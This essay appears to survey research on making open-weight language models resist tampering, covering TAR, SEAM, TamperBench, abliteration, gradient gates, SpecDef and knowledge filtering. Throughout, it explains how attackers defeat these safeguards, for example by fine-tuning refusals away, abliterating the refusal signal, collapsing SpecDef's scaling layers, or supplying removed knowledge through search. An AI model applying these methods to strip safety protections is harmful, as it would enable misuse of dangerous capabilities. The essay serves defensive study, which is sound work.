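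1. Fine-tune a copy of the model on dangerous text for 64 steps, as an attacker would.
2. At several points during this simulated attack, measure how uncertain the copy is about dangerous text.
3. Work out how the copy's weights should change to make it more uncertain.
4. Apply that change to the original model, along with a second change that preserves its performance on harmless text.

Suppose the simulated attack moves one weight from 1 to 1.3, and lowering the copy's weight by 0.1 would make the copy more uncertain about virology. TAR lowers the original weight by 0.1, from 1 to 0.9. The original model gradually moves to a place from which the simulated attacks no longer succeed. The whole objective is to minimise

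λ_TR × (average tamper-resistance loss after an attack) + λ_retain × (loss on harmless text without an attack)

where the two λs set the balance between resistance and general ability.

Earlier work used a tamper-resistance loss intended to maximise the attacker's prediction error. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried this, the error rose sharply in the first few steps of an attack and then fell. Maximising uncertainty instead kept the error high throughout the simulated attacks.

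The table gives their results for Llama-3-8B. Random guessing would score 25% on the dangerous subjects. The results after an attack are averages over 24 to 26 fine-tuning attacks.

| Subject removed | Unprotected model | TAR before attack | TAR after attack | RMU after attack | General accuracy, unprotected → TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 64.9% | 67.3% → 54.7% |
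| Chemical security | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 46.0% | 68.2% → 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 42.2% | 68.2% → 60.7% |

TAR resisted these attacks far better than the unlearning method RMU, but general accuracy fell by an average of 10.6 percentage points. A lower λ_TR preserved more general ability but gave less protection. TAR was much less effective at preserving refusal. After fine-tuning attacks, the TAR model complied with 64% of harmful requests, compared with 73% for the ordinary Llama model.

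When TAR withstood an attack, the attacked model usually lost general ability too. Tamirisa and colleagues consider this acceptable because it is the attacker's job to preserve that ability. Honest users can still fine-tune the model on an unrelated subject. Training on economics raised economics accuracy by five points and barely affected the biosecurity score. But if an honest user's data accidentally includes some dangerous text, training on it may ruin their model.

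### Self-destructing models

For TAR, the damage to an attacked model is a by-product. Other researchers have made it the goal. Peter Henderson and colleagues proposed "self-destructing models" in 2023 and trained BERT-style models against simulated attacks. A 2025 method called SEAM applies the idea to modern language models. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (May 2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, describe its central loss as

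self-destruction loss = cosine similarity between the gradient for harmful replies and the gradient for harmless replies

The similarity is 1 when the gradients point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Training pushes it towards −1. Suppose one weight's gradient is −2 for harmful replies and 2 for harmless ones. An attacker who trains the model on harmful replies with a learning rate of 0.1 raises the weight by 0.2 in one step. The loss on harmful replies falls by about 0.4, but the loss on harmless replies rises by the same amount, so the model gets worse at giving harmless replies as it learns to give harmful ones.

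The term "self-destructing" overstates the protection SEAM provides. A secure chip can erase its only copy of a key when someone opens it, but an attacker who ruins a self-destructing model still has the original file and can try again with different settings. They can also try to repair the ruined model, as Brown and colleagues repaired their badly compressed one with very little training. SEAM also sets the gradients against each other only at the released weights, so they may no longer oppose each other once an attacker has changed those weights.

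### TAR under wider tests

TAR's protection looked much weaker when other researchers tested it. The original version of the paper claimed resistance to up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) repeated three of the original paper's attacks with the official code, changing only the random seed, which determines the order of the training examples. They ran each attack five times, and the most successful run of each raised the model's accuracy on the biosecurity test above 60%, close to that of the unprotected model.

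Tamirisa and colleagues traced part of the problem to a bug that made their test attacks use the same data orderings as the simulated attacks in training. After fixing it, they found that TAR held up consistently for 500 steps, but its results were unpredictable at 1,000.

An average over many attacks hides this weakness, because an attacker needs only one success. If an attack works one time in five, someone who runs it ten times has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once. Qi and colleagues also point out that 20 of the 28 attacks in the original biosecurity evaluation were variations on fine-tuning with the same dataset, so the average was weak evidence about other kinds of attack.

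TAR seemed to work by making the first steps of fine-tuning unstable, and attacks that avoided this instability succeeded much more reliably. Fine-tuning on text that TAR was meant to leave alone also restored most of the biosecurity score, so the knowledge must still have been in the weights. The first released version of the model scored above 45% without any fine-tuning when the questions were put in a different format. A later version fixed this but was overly cautious about harmless biology.

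Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, measured how quickly an attacker could raise a model's score on WMDP-Bio above 60%. At the lowest of five learning rates, the TAR model was still at 31% after 510 steps. At the highest, TAR slowed the attacker, but less than filtering did. The TAR model passed 60% after about 66 steps, compared with 10 for the unprotected Llama model, 23 for a model treated with RMU, and 126 for a filtered model from *Deep Ignorance*.

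### TamperBench

Researchers had tested defences against different attacks and measured success in different ways, so their results were hard to compare. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, February 2026) introduced a common test and applied it to 21 open models with up to eight billion weights. Five of the models, including TAR, were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other teams had trained to resist attacks.

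The benchmark has nine attacks. Two fine-tune the model on harmless data, as an honest user might. Six fine-tune it on harmful data in different ways, and one alters the model's internal representations while it runs. For each model and attack, the researchers tried 40 settings and kept the one that produced the most harmful model. They scored harmfulness with StrongREJECT, which rates replies to harmful requests from 0 to 1 based on whether the model complies and how specific and convincing the reply is.

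They rejected any attack that reduced the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by more than 10% of its original value. StrongREJECT scores overstate the danger of a model that agrees to everything but understands little. Without this rule, the most "harmful" version of Qwen3-8B answered only 18% of MMLU-Pro questions correctly, compared with 59% before the attack.

Every model failed against at least one attack, with a worst-case harmfulness score above 0.74. For undefended models with seven or eight billion weights, the worst case was between 0.86 and 0.90. TAR lowered the worst case from 0.88 to 0.76, but the TAR model scored only 0.18 on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended model. Answers in the wrong format accounted for 0.08 of that drop, and wrong answers accounted for the rest.

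Hossain and colleagues also themselves applied seven defences to three models. Four changed average harmfulness under malicious attacks by no more than 0.04 on two of the models. Two others severely damaged the Llama models, cutting their MMLU-Pro scores to between 0.07 and 0.09, and attackers could still make these models harmful.

Some defences worked better against a weaker attack with at most 64 training steps and 2% harmful data. With tuned settings, a defence called Booster lowered the harmfulness of the attacked Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. Such a defence could help an honest user whose data contain a few harmful examples. Against the full-strength version of the same attack, no tuned defence brought harmfulness below 0.82.

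In preliminary tests, larger models showed no sign of being safer. Fine-tuning on harmful data raised the harmfulness score to 0.86 for Qwen3-32B and 0.93 for Llama-3-70B-Instruct, slightly higher than for the smaller models in the same families. TamperBench tests whether models still refuse harmful requests after tampering, so its results don't apply to models that never learned the dangerous knowledge.

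### Attacks that need no training

TAR and SEAM are both designed to defend a model against harmful fine-tuning. But an attacker usually fine-tunes a model to stop it from refusing, rather than to teach it something new, and other methods can stop refusals without any training. Kuo and colleagues tested two of them. *Abliteration* edits the weights to suppress the model's internal signal for refusal, and *prefilling* supplies the opening words of a compliant reply.

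The table shows the share of harmful requests that produced a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. BeaverTails, AdvBench and HarmBench are collections of such requests.

| Requests | Defence | No attack | Prefilling | Abliteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | None | 13% | 20% | 85% |
| | SEAM | 2% | 6% | 73% |
| | TAR | 5% | 9% | 26% |
| AdvBench | None | 5% | 10% | 97% |
| | SEAM | 0% | 7% | 96% |
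| | TAR | 4% | 13% | 62% |
| HarmBench | None | 7% | 11% | 97% |
| | SEAM | 1% | 10% | 93% |
| | TAR | 29% | 27% | 33% |

SEAM gave almost no protection against abliteration. It makes harmful learning damage the model, but abliteration involves no learning, and the harmful knowledge is already in the model.

TAR did better, although it scored only 47% on MMLU, compared with 68% for the undefended model. Kuo and colleagues simulated attacks of 4 to 16 steps in training instead of 64, so their TAR models may have been weaker than the original.

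The abliteration figures somewhat favor the attacker, because a request counts as successful if any of 96 versions of the edit produced a harmful answer. With a single version chosen in advance, the success rate on BeaverTails was 58% for SEAM and only 6% for TAR. The TAR result on HarmBench is also uncertain, because the paper reports 33% in one table and 77% in another for what should be the same search.

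Kuo and colleagues propose a defence called abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), which resembles TAR but simulates abliteration instead of fine-tuning. In each training step, it finds the edit that makes the model most likely to give harmful replies, then changes the original weights so that the edited model would be worse at producing them. It also trains the unedited model to refuse.

On a Gemma model with one billion weights, ART reduced the success rate of abliteration from 93% to 49%. Adding ART to SEAM reduced the rate from 80% to 64%, and adding it to TAR reduced the rate from 76% to 55%. The model with ART alone also refused 11% of harmless requests, whereas the original refused none.

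On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, ART lowered the success rate of abliteration from 99% to 65% but did nothing to stop fine-tuning, which still succeeded 77% of the time. With TAR and ART together, abliteration succeeded 67% of the time and fine-tuning 43%. Each defence helps mainly against the kind of attack it simulates. Tamirisa and colleagues had seen the same pattern while developing TAR, when an early version failed against one type of fine-tuning attack. After they added that type to the training loop, the accuracy the attack recovered fell from 58.7% to 29.7%. A developer can add attacks to the loop only until the model is released.

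### A gate that blocks harmful learning

*Gradient Immunity* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, August 2026) describes another approach, which inserts a small component that prevents the model from learning from harmful examples. The paper assumes that the developer publishes most of the weights for users to fine-tune but protects this component from being changed, for example by encrypting it or merging it with other parts of the network.

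Their component follows the last transformer layer. It receives a list of activations h and calculates

O(h) = (hWhᵀ)h

where W is a fixed grid of weights. The part in brackets is a single number, so this step only rescales h. A second step, the *inverse adapter*, restores the original size, so the model's answers stay the same.

During training, error signals travel backwards through the network, and every term in the signal that passes through this component contains hW. The researchers choose W so that hW is nearly zero for harmful examples. The layers below therefore receive almost no error signal from those examples and learn almost nothing from them.

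Suppose the activations h have two entries, and W keeps only the second. A harmful example might produce (3, 0.003), and a harmless one (3, 2). The component divides the size of hW by the size of h, which gives about 0.001 for the harmful example and 0.55 for the harmless one. With a threshold of 0.004, it blocks the first signal completely and lets the second through.

Huang, Zeng and colleagues tested the component in Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-8B with three sets of harmful requests. Without protection, fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples raised the success rate of harmful requests to between 22% and 78%. With the component in place, fine-tuning left the rate unchanged, at between 1% and 7%.

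That perfect score follows almost directly from the design of the test. The researchers set the threshold high enough to block every example the attacker would use, and the attacker trained only layers below the component. Those layers could not learn from the harmful examples because no signal from them got through. A real attacker could use examples the developer had never seen. The threshold also blocked 21% of harmless examples for Qwen and 31% for Llama in the hardest of the three datasets.

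The gate can fail even without an attack. In another test, the researchers trained a protected model on harmless data unlike the examples they had used to set the threshold. The gate still worked after small updates, but after the largest ones, the share of harmful examples it blocked fell from 100% to zero.

The biggest question is whether an attacker can remove the component. *Gradient Immunity* excludes attackers who delete, bypass, replace or retrain it, on the grounds that this would require far more resources than ordinary fine-tuning. But the inverse adapter cancels the component's effect on the model's answers almost perfectly. In all six settings, the model with the adapter predicted the same next token as the original in every test case. An attacker who removed the component would therefore lose none of the model's ability.

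This is the problem of separability again. Removing a safety component does the model little harm unless the component also does something the model needs, just as removing the 13 units in the earlier made-up example left the other 987 with all the dangerous knowledge. Huang, Zeng and colleagues suggest merging the inverse adapter with the transformer layer that follows it, so that an attacker could not remove one without damaging the other. They describe their experiment with merging as preliminary. In their main tests, the adapter comes after the last transformer layer, so it has no following layer to merge with.

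Even after a successful merger, the attacker would only need to rebuild one layer, either by imitating it or by copying the original from a public base model. For Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-8B, they could download the whole original model.

### What theory says about slowing an attacker

The developer builds the defence once, before release, and the attacker can then study it for as long as they like before responding. Rosati and colleagues prove a limit on defences that work by slowing down fine-tuning.

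Fine-tuning is slow when the loss has high *curvature*, meaning that its slope changes sharply as the weights move. For a simple bowl-shaped loss and the best method that uses only slopes, the number of steps k that guarantees success is

k ≥ √(2L × distance² ÷ ε) − 1

Here L is the curvature, the distance is how far the weights have to move, and ε is the remaining error the attacker will accept. Quadrupling the curvature roughly doubles the number of steps. A pretrained model is already close to weights that do well on most new tasks, so a developer can't do much about the distance and has to raise the curvature instead.

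Rosati and colleagues raise it with a method called SpecDef, which greatly enlarges a few of the values that determine how strongly a layer amplifies its input. SpecDef then adds another layer that cancels the change. For example, if a layer multiplies its input by 2, SpecDef could multiply by 20,000 and then by 0.0001, which gives the same output. But if fine-tuning raises the 0.0001 by 0.001, the combined factor rises from 2 to 22. Training steps of ordinary size therefore ruin the model, and steps small enough to avoid this are too small to teach it anything.

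With a multiplier of 10,000, SpecDef blocked every attempt to restore dangerous biology knowledge to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, at all five learning rates. The model's scores on general tests changed by no more than one percentage point, even with much larger multipliers. By these measures, SpecDef was far more tamper-resistant than TAR and did much less damage to general capabilities.

Yet an attacker who understands SpecDef can undo it. Rosati and colleagues prove that replacing each affected layer with k layers can reduce the largest amplification from M to M^(1/k). If the amplification is 10,000, four layers reduce it to 10 each. If the developer raises the amplification to 100 million, the attacker needs only eight layers to do the same. The number of layers needed therefore grows very slowly as the developer strengthens the defence. Rosati and colleagues also acknowledge a simpler attack,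 which is to combine each altered layer with the one that cancels it.

They argue that, given some standard assumptions about the network, the result covers every defence that works by increasing curvature without changing the model's outputs. With the Llama model, they tested the attack on only one altered layer because they lacked the computing power for more.

The theorem does not rule out all durable resistance, because it does not cover models that lack the necessary knowledge. To attack such a model, someone needs suitable data as well as fast training. Rosati and colleagues conclude that future defences will have to do something other than slow training down.

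### Whether raising the cost is enough

Defenders can reply that no safeguard is unbreakable and that, as Casper and colleagues accept, the aim is only to make tampering take more effort. Tamirisa and colleagues present TAR as a supplement to other measures. Qi and colleagues, who broke TAR, agree that such defences may still increase the effort required of some attackers. They compare a well-defined claim of tamper resistance to the rating on a household safe. A TL-15 rating means that an expert with a limited set of common tools will need at least 15 minutes to break in. A developer could similarly state which attacks a model resists and for how long.

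But attacks have cost very little so far. The essay *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* estimates that the 10,000-step attack in *Deep Ignorance* costs about $200, or two cents per step, which is twice the earlier estimate from GPU prices. At that rate, 500 steps would cost $10, and the 5,000 steps that TAR originally claimed to resist would cost $100. Trying 40 different settings for 500 steps each, the same number of settings that TamperBench uses for each attack, would cost about $400.

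These prices are for small models. If the cost of each step rose in proportion to model size, 500 steps on a trillion-weight model would cost about $1,400. The number of steps might also change with size, but the essay reports no known rigorous study of how it does so for different safeguards. A developer therefore can't extrapolate from today's experiments to a frontier model.

The cost of fine-tuning also matters less if one attacker can share the result with everyone. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open text models to disable their safeguards, and anyone can download the results. A defence that stops 99% of attackers would protect a published model only until one of the remaining 1% shared a copy with the safeguards disabled. The defence might do more against a thief who wanted to keep a stolen model secret, but a thief able to steal a frontier model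 could probably afford the fine-tuning too.

Making a safeguard harder to remove is most useful against accidents. Rosati and colleagues distinguish "safety", where nobody is trying to defeat the safeguard, from "security", where someone is. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on its own records has no reason to add layers or search through 40 settings, so even a modest barrier could stop it from accidentally removing the model's refusal behaviour.

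## What a remainder can still do

A remainder can be dangerous even if nobody repairs it. A developer who filters virology out of the training data, or deletes a virology module, still has a model that can reason, write programs and explain ordinary biology. Someone planning harm needs those abilities too, and may be able to get the missing facts elsewhere.

### Skills that serve both sides

Two abilities are *entangled* if removing one damages the other. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that hazardous and harmless scientific tasks share vocabulary, sentence patterns and lines of reasoning, so training that weakens the hazardous ones also changes weights that the harmless ones use. A developer can leave the shared skills in place, where they also help with dangerous tasks, or remove them and make the model worse at harmless tasks.

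The severity of the problem depends on the field. Suppose a harmful virology project has ten steps, and six depend on facts that appear only in specialist papers. Removing those papers would block six steps. A computer break-in might also have ten steps, but nine might need only programming and knowledge of how networks work, so removing every text about hacking would block just one.

Virology seems to be closer to the first case. When Roland and colleagues deleted a module, most of the damage to their models' predictions fell on a small number of words specific to the module's subject. The core could still predict the rest of the text.

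In cybersecurity, attackers and defenders need much the same skills. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), which discusses how to give defenders better access to AI than attackers, pairs them like this:

| Attackers need to | Defenders need to |
|---|---|
| Research their targets | Monitor threats and their own systems |
| Build and automate attack software | Build and automate security software |
| Use general and specialised tools to reach their goals | Run and tune security tools and controls |
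| Stay hidden during and after an attack | Detect, investigate and respond to attacks |

In the second row, the paper's definitions of the two skills differ only in purpose, and a data filter can't detect what a reader will use a programming lesson for. The skills in the last row differ more, but people who look for intruders have to know how intruders hide.

*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that defenders need AI with offensive skills, and suggests restricting those skills to authorised users. It considers the objection that expert hacking may be harder to train than other skills, partly because good data is hard to get. But recent models have become better at hacking without much special training.

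ITPro reports that Anthropic experimented with reducing the cyber capabilities of Claude Opus 4.7 during training. With safeguards off, its successor, Opus 4.8, did somewhat better on most of Anthropic's cyber tests. Opus 5 then surpassed Opus 4.8, although Anthropic had not specifically trained it for cyber tasks. Anthropic thinks Opus 5's cyber skills probably come from general improvement, and gives the same explanation for those of the less capable Sonnet 5.

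Leaving out the offensive training may still have helped, because Opus 5 fell short of Mythos 5, a model that Anthropic had withheld from general release. But Mythos 5 may have done better because it is a stronger model overall. A fair test would compare two versions of Opus 5, one with the offensive training and one without.

Anthropic uses classifiers to separate some harmful uses from helpful ones. According to SecurityWeek, Opus 5 is allowed to search source code for vulnerabilities, but the classifiers block requests to write exploits or carry out penetration tests. Like any external filter, they would not stop someone who stole the weights.

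### Supplying the missing knowledge

An adversary can also give a model the missing knowledge without training it, by putting the relevant text in the prompt or letting the model search for it. O'Brien and colleagues tested this on their filtered models with 1,000 multiple-choice questions, each based on the abstract of a paper on dual-use biology. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the questions, with instructions to make them hard for a non-expert without the abstract but trivial with it.

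The filtered models did well when the abstract was in the prompt. Circuit breaking, the safeguard that scrambles a model's activations on harmful text, made models fail even when the answer was in the prompt. But no defence the researchers tried, including filtering and circuit breaking together, withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

This test required a model to find one answer in one short passage, which is much easier than combining many papers into a working plan. O'Brien and colleagues also point out that a person who can find the information by searching may not need the model. That argument is good for single facts but weaker for an agent that can read hundreds of papers, compare their methods and write the necessary software.

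In *Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) used four unlearning methods to remove facts about public figures from Qwen-3-4B, a model with four billion weights. GA makes the model worse at predicting the facts, RT trains it to decline questions about them, and DPO and NPO train it to disfavour the true answers. The researchers then tested each version as an agent with tools such as web search, and scored its replies by how much of the correct answer's wording they contained.

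| Version | No tools | With tools | With tools, after extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 57.7 | 74.6 | – |
| GA | 45.8 | 61.1 | 51.6 |
| DPO | 51.1 | 67.1 | 53.9 |
| RT | 42.9 | 67.5 | 52.2 |
| NPO | 44.6 | 68.6 | 47.5 |

With tools, every unlearned version scored higher than the original model did from memory. In a similar test on the contents of books, NPO lowered the score from 37.9 to 9.7, and tools brought it back up to 29.8. Unlearning still had some effect, since the original model with tools scored higher than all four unlearned versions.

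The last column shows the results of a defence proposed by Chen and colleagues, who trained the agents by reinforcement learning with penalties for searching for the removed facts or revealing them. This teaches the model a behaviour, much like refusal. It may restrain someone who controls only the prompts and tools, but a thief with the weights could probably fine-tune it away.

These results probably overstate how much search would help with a weapon, because facts about celebrities are easy to find online, while some laboratory skills are barely written down. The models had also gone through unlearning rather than filtering, so the search results may have revived knowledge still in the weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, nevertheless cites search as a limit on filtering too.

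A model can even pick up a little of a field that didn't exist when its training data was written. *Introducing talkie* describes a model with 13 billion weights trained only on text from before 1931. Its developers gave such models example Python functions and up to 100 attempts at each programming problem. In one case, the prompt contained a function that encoded a message by shifting each letter five places forward, and the model wrote a correct function to decode it. This was a small step, because the solution is nearly the same as the example with a plus changed to a minus, but the model had to work out what to change in a language it had never seen in training.

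A reader of Roland and colleagues' article on the forum LessWrong asked whether removing knowledge would still be useful once models could learn or derive it again. Someone argued in reply that it would, because the developer of a closed model could monitor users' prompts and an adversary would have to pay for the model to read millions of tokens.

A thief who runs a stolen copy avoids the monitoring, and having the model read the papers costs little. A model does roughly two calculations per weight for each token it reads. If it uses 100 billion weights per token, reading five million tokens takes about 10¹⁸ calculations, or about 40 minutes on one data-centre GPU. At $3 an hour, that costs about $2. Putting all the papers in one very long prompt would cost more, but the thief could feed them in one at a time and have the model take notes.

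For closed models, this weakness of filtering can be useful. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a developer could filter dangerous knowledge out of the weights and keep it in a database that only trusted users' models can search. The held-back part would then be a collection of documents, which a thief who took only the weights would not get. This approach works best for knowledge that is hard to find elsewhere.

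### Why a larger remainder can be more dangerous

In the scaling experiment by Roland and colleagues, larger remainders did better on the removed subjects than smaller ones, even though they fell further behind full models of the same size.

The table uses invented figures for two models to show how both can be true. The losses are measured on virology text, and a lower loss means better prediction. The compute ratios come from the simplified learning curve used earlier, with α = 0.1.

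| Model size | Loss of ordinary model | Loss of remainder | Gap | Compute ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 3.60 | 3.70 | 0.10 | 0.76 |
| Large | 2.60 | 2.90 | 0.30 | 0.34 |

The gap tripled and the compute ratio fell by more than half, so removal worked better in the large model by either relative measure. Yet the large remainder still predicts virology text much better than even the small ordinary model, which kept all its virology knowledge. If a model became dangerous once its loss on that text fell to 3.00, the large remainder would be dangerous even though the small ordinary model would be safe.

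This is unsurprising given the scale of the actual experiment. The largest model had about 100 times as many weights as the smallest and was trained on about 100 times as much text, so its training used about 10,000 times as much compute. With a ratio of 0.34, the largest model's remainder would match an ordinary model of the same size trained with about 3,400 times the compute of the smallest model's entire training run. To cancel out the growth in compute, the ratio would have to be thousands of times smaller.

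A lower loss doesn't prove that a model is more dangerous, though, because some of the improvement is in predicting ordinary English. To find out how much more the larger remainders could do, a developer would have to test each one on dangerous tasks and compare the results with a fixed limit rather than with the full model.

### Borrowing from another model

An adversary might also combine the remainder with an open model that has the missing knowledge. The open model can be much weaker overall, as long as it can answer the remainder's queries.

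Suppose a harmful project succeeds only if the adversary has both the right facts and a workable plan. An older open model supplies the right facts 80% of the time but a workable plan only 10% of the time. The remainder supplies the facts 30% of the time and the plan 70% of the time. If the two are independent, the chances of success are:

- open model alone: 0.8 × 0.1 = 8%
- remainder alone: 0.3 × 0.7 = 21%
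- both together: 0.8 × 0.7 = 56%

The remainder may therefore look fairly safe when tested alone and still be dangerous when used with another model. A realistic test would give it access to the best open model available.

The open model could also make repair easier by writing training text about the missing subject. O'Brien and colleagues think that hazardous datasets may be much harder to make than the harmless substitute they used. An open model that already knew the subject could help produce them, though any mistakes in its text would pass into the repaired model.

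How long the held-back part stays valuable depends on how quickly open models improve. Casper and colleagues, drawing on studies from 2024 and 2025, estimate that open models are 6 to 12 months behind closed ones. In December 2026, the best open models are still some months behind the leading closed ones. If the lag were eight months and a developer published a remainder three months after finishing the full model, an open model with the same knowledge could appear about five months after that release.

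It would take longer if the developers of open models also filtered out that knowledge. But a single capable, unfiltered release would be enough, because nobody can recall the copies. Progress in open models also makes the remainder less valuable to an adversary, who can get the same general ability elsewhere.

### How long the delay might last

Supporters of partial removal can argue that even a temporary delay is useful because it gives defenders time to develop vaccines or fix software. People without expert knowledge may never manage to restore what was removed.

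Combining filtering with another method may lengthen the delay further. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained models on data without medical text and, at intervals during pretraining, deliberately made them worse at predicting such text. An attacker then needed more than 20 times as many tokens of medical text as after filtering alone to bring a model with a billion weights up to an unfiltered model's performance on medical papers. Larger models also had a better trade-off between this protection and performance on other text.

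Repairing the filtered model in the Wikipedia experiment took 3.6% of the original training compute. A 20-fold increase would raise that to 72%, an excellent result under the repair test. But the 3.6% and the 20-fold increase come from different experiments, and better attacks have sharply reduced the apparent strength of earlier defences such as TAR. Making fine-tuning harder also doesn't necessarily stop a model from using medical text in its prompt.

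Sceptics can reply that general ability will soon make up for the missing knowledge. A better model needs fewer facts, finds them faster and infers more of them from its existing knowledge. Casper and colleagues leave open whether unsafe abilities can emerge from harmless training data. If they can, a filter that removes only harmful data will not prevent them for long.

Both sides could measure the delay as the time between the first full model that can do a dangerous task and the first remainder that can. If a full model passed a test in January and a newer remainder passed it in October, removal would have delayed the capability by nine months.

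Controlled trials would help settle the question for biology. If non-experts with a filtered agent and a search engine did no better than those with only the search engine, that would support the case for delay. If they did nearly as well as those with an unfiltered agent, the sceptics would be right. If repair still took substantial resources after a determined search for better attacks, that would also support the case for delay, especially in large models.

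For cybersecurity, developers could measure how long a model without offensive training takes to match an earlier model they considered too dangerous to release widely. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released only to a limited group, would be a suitable benchmark. Opus 4.8 was still substantially behind Mythos Preview, so the delay lasted at least until then.
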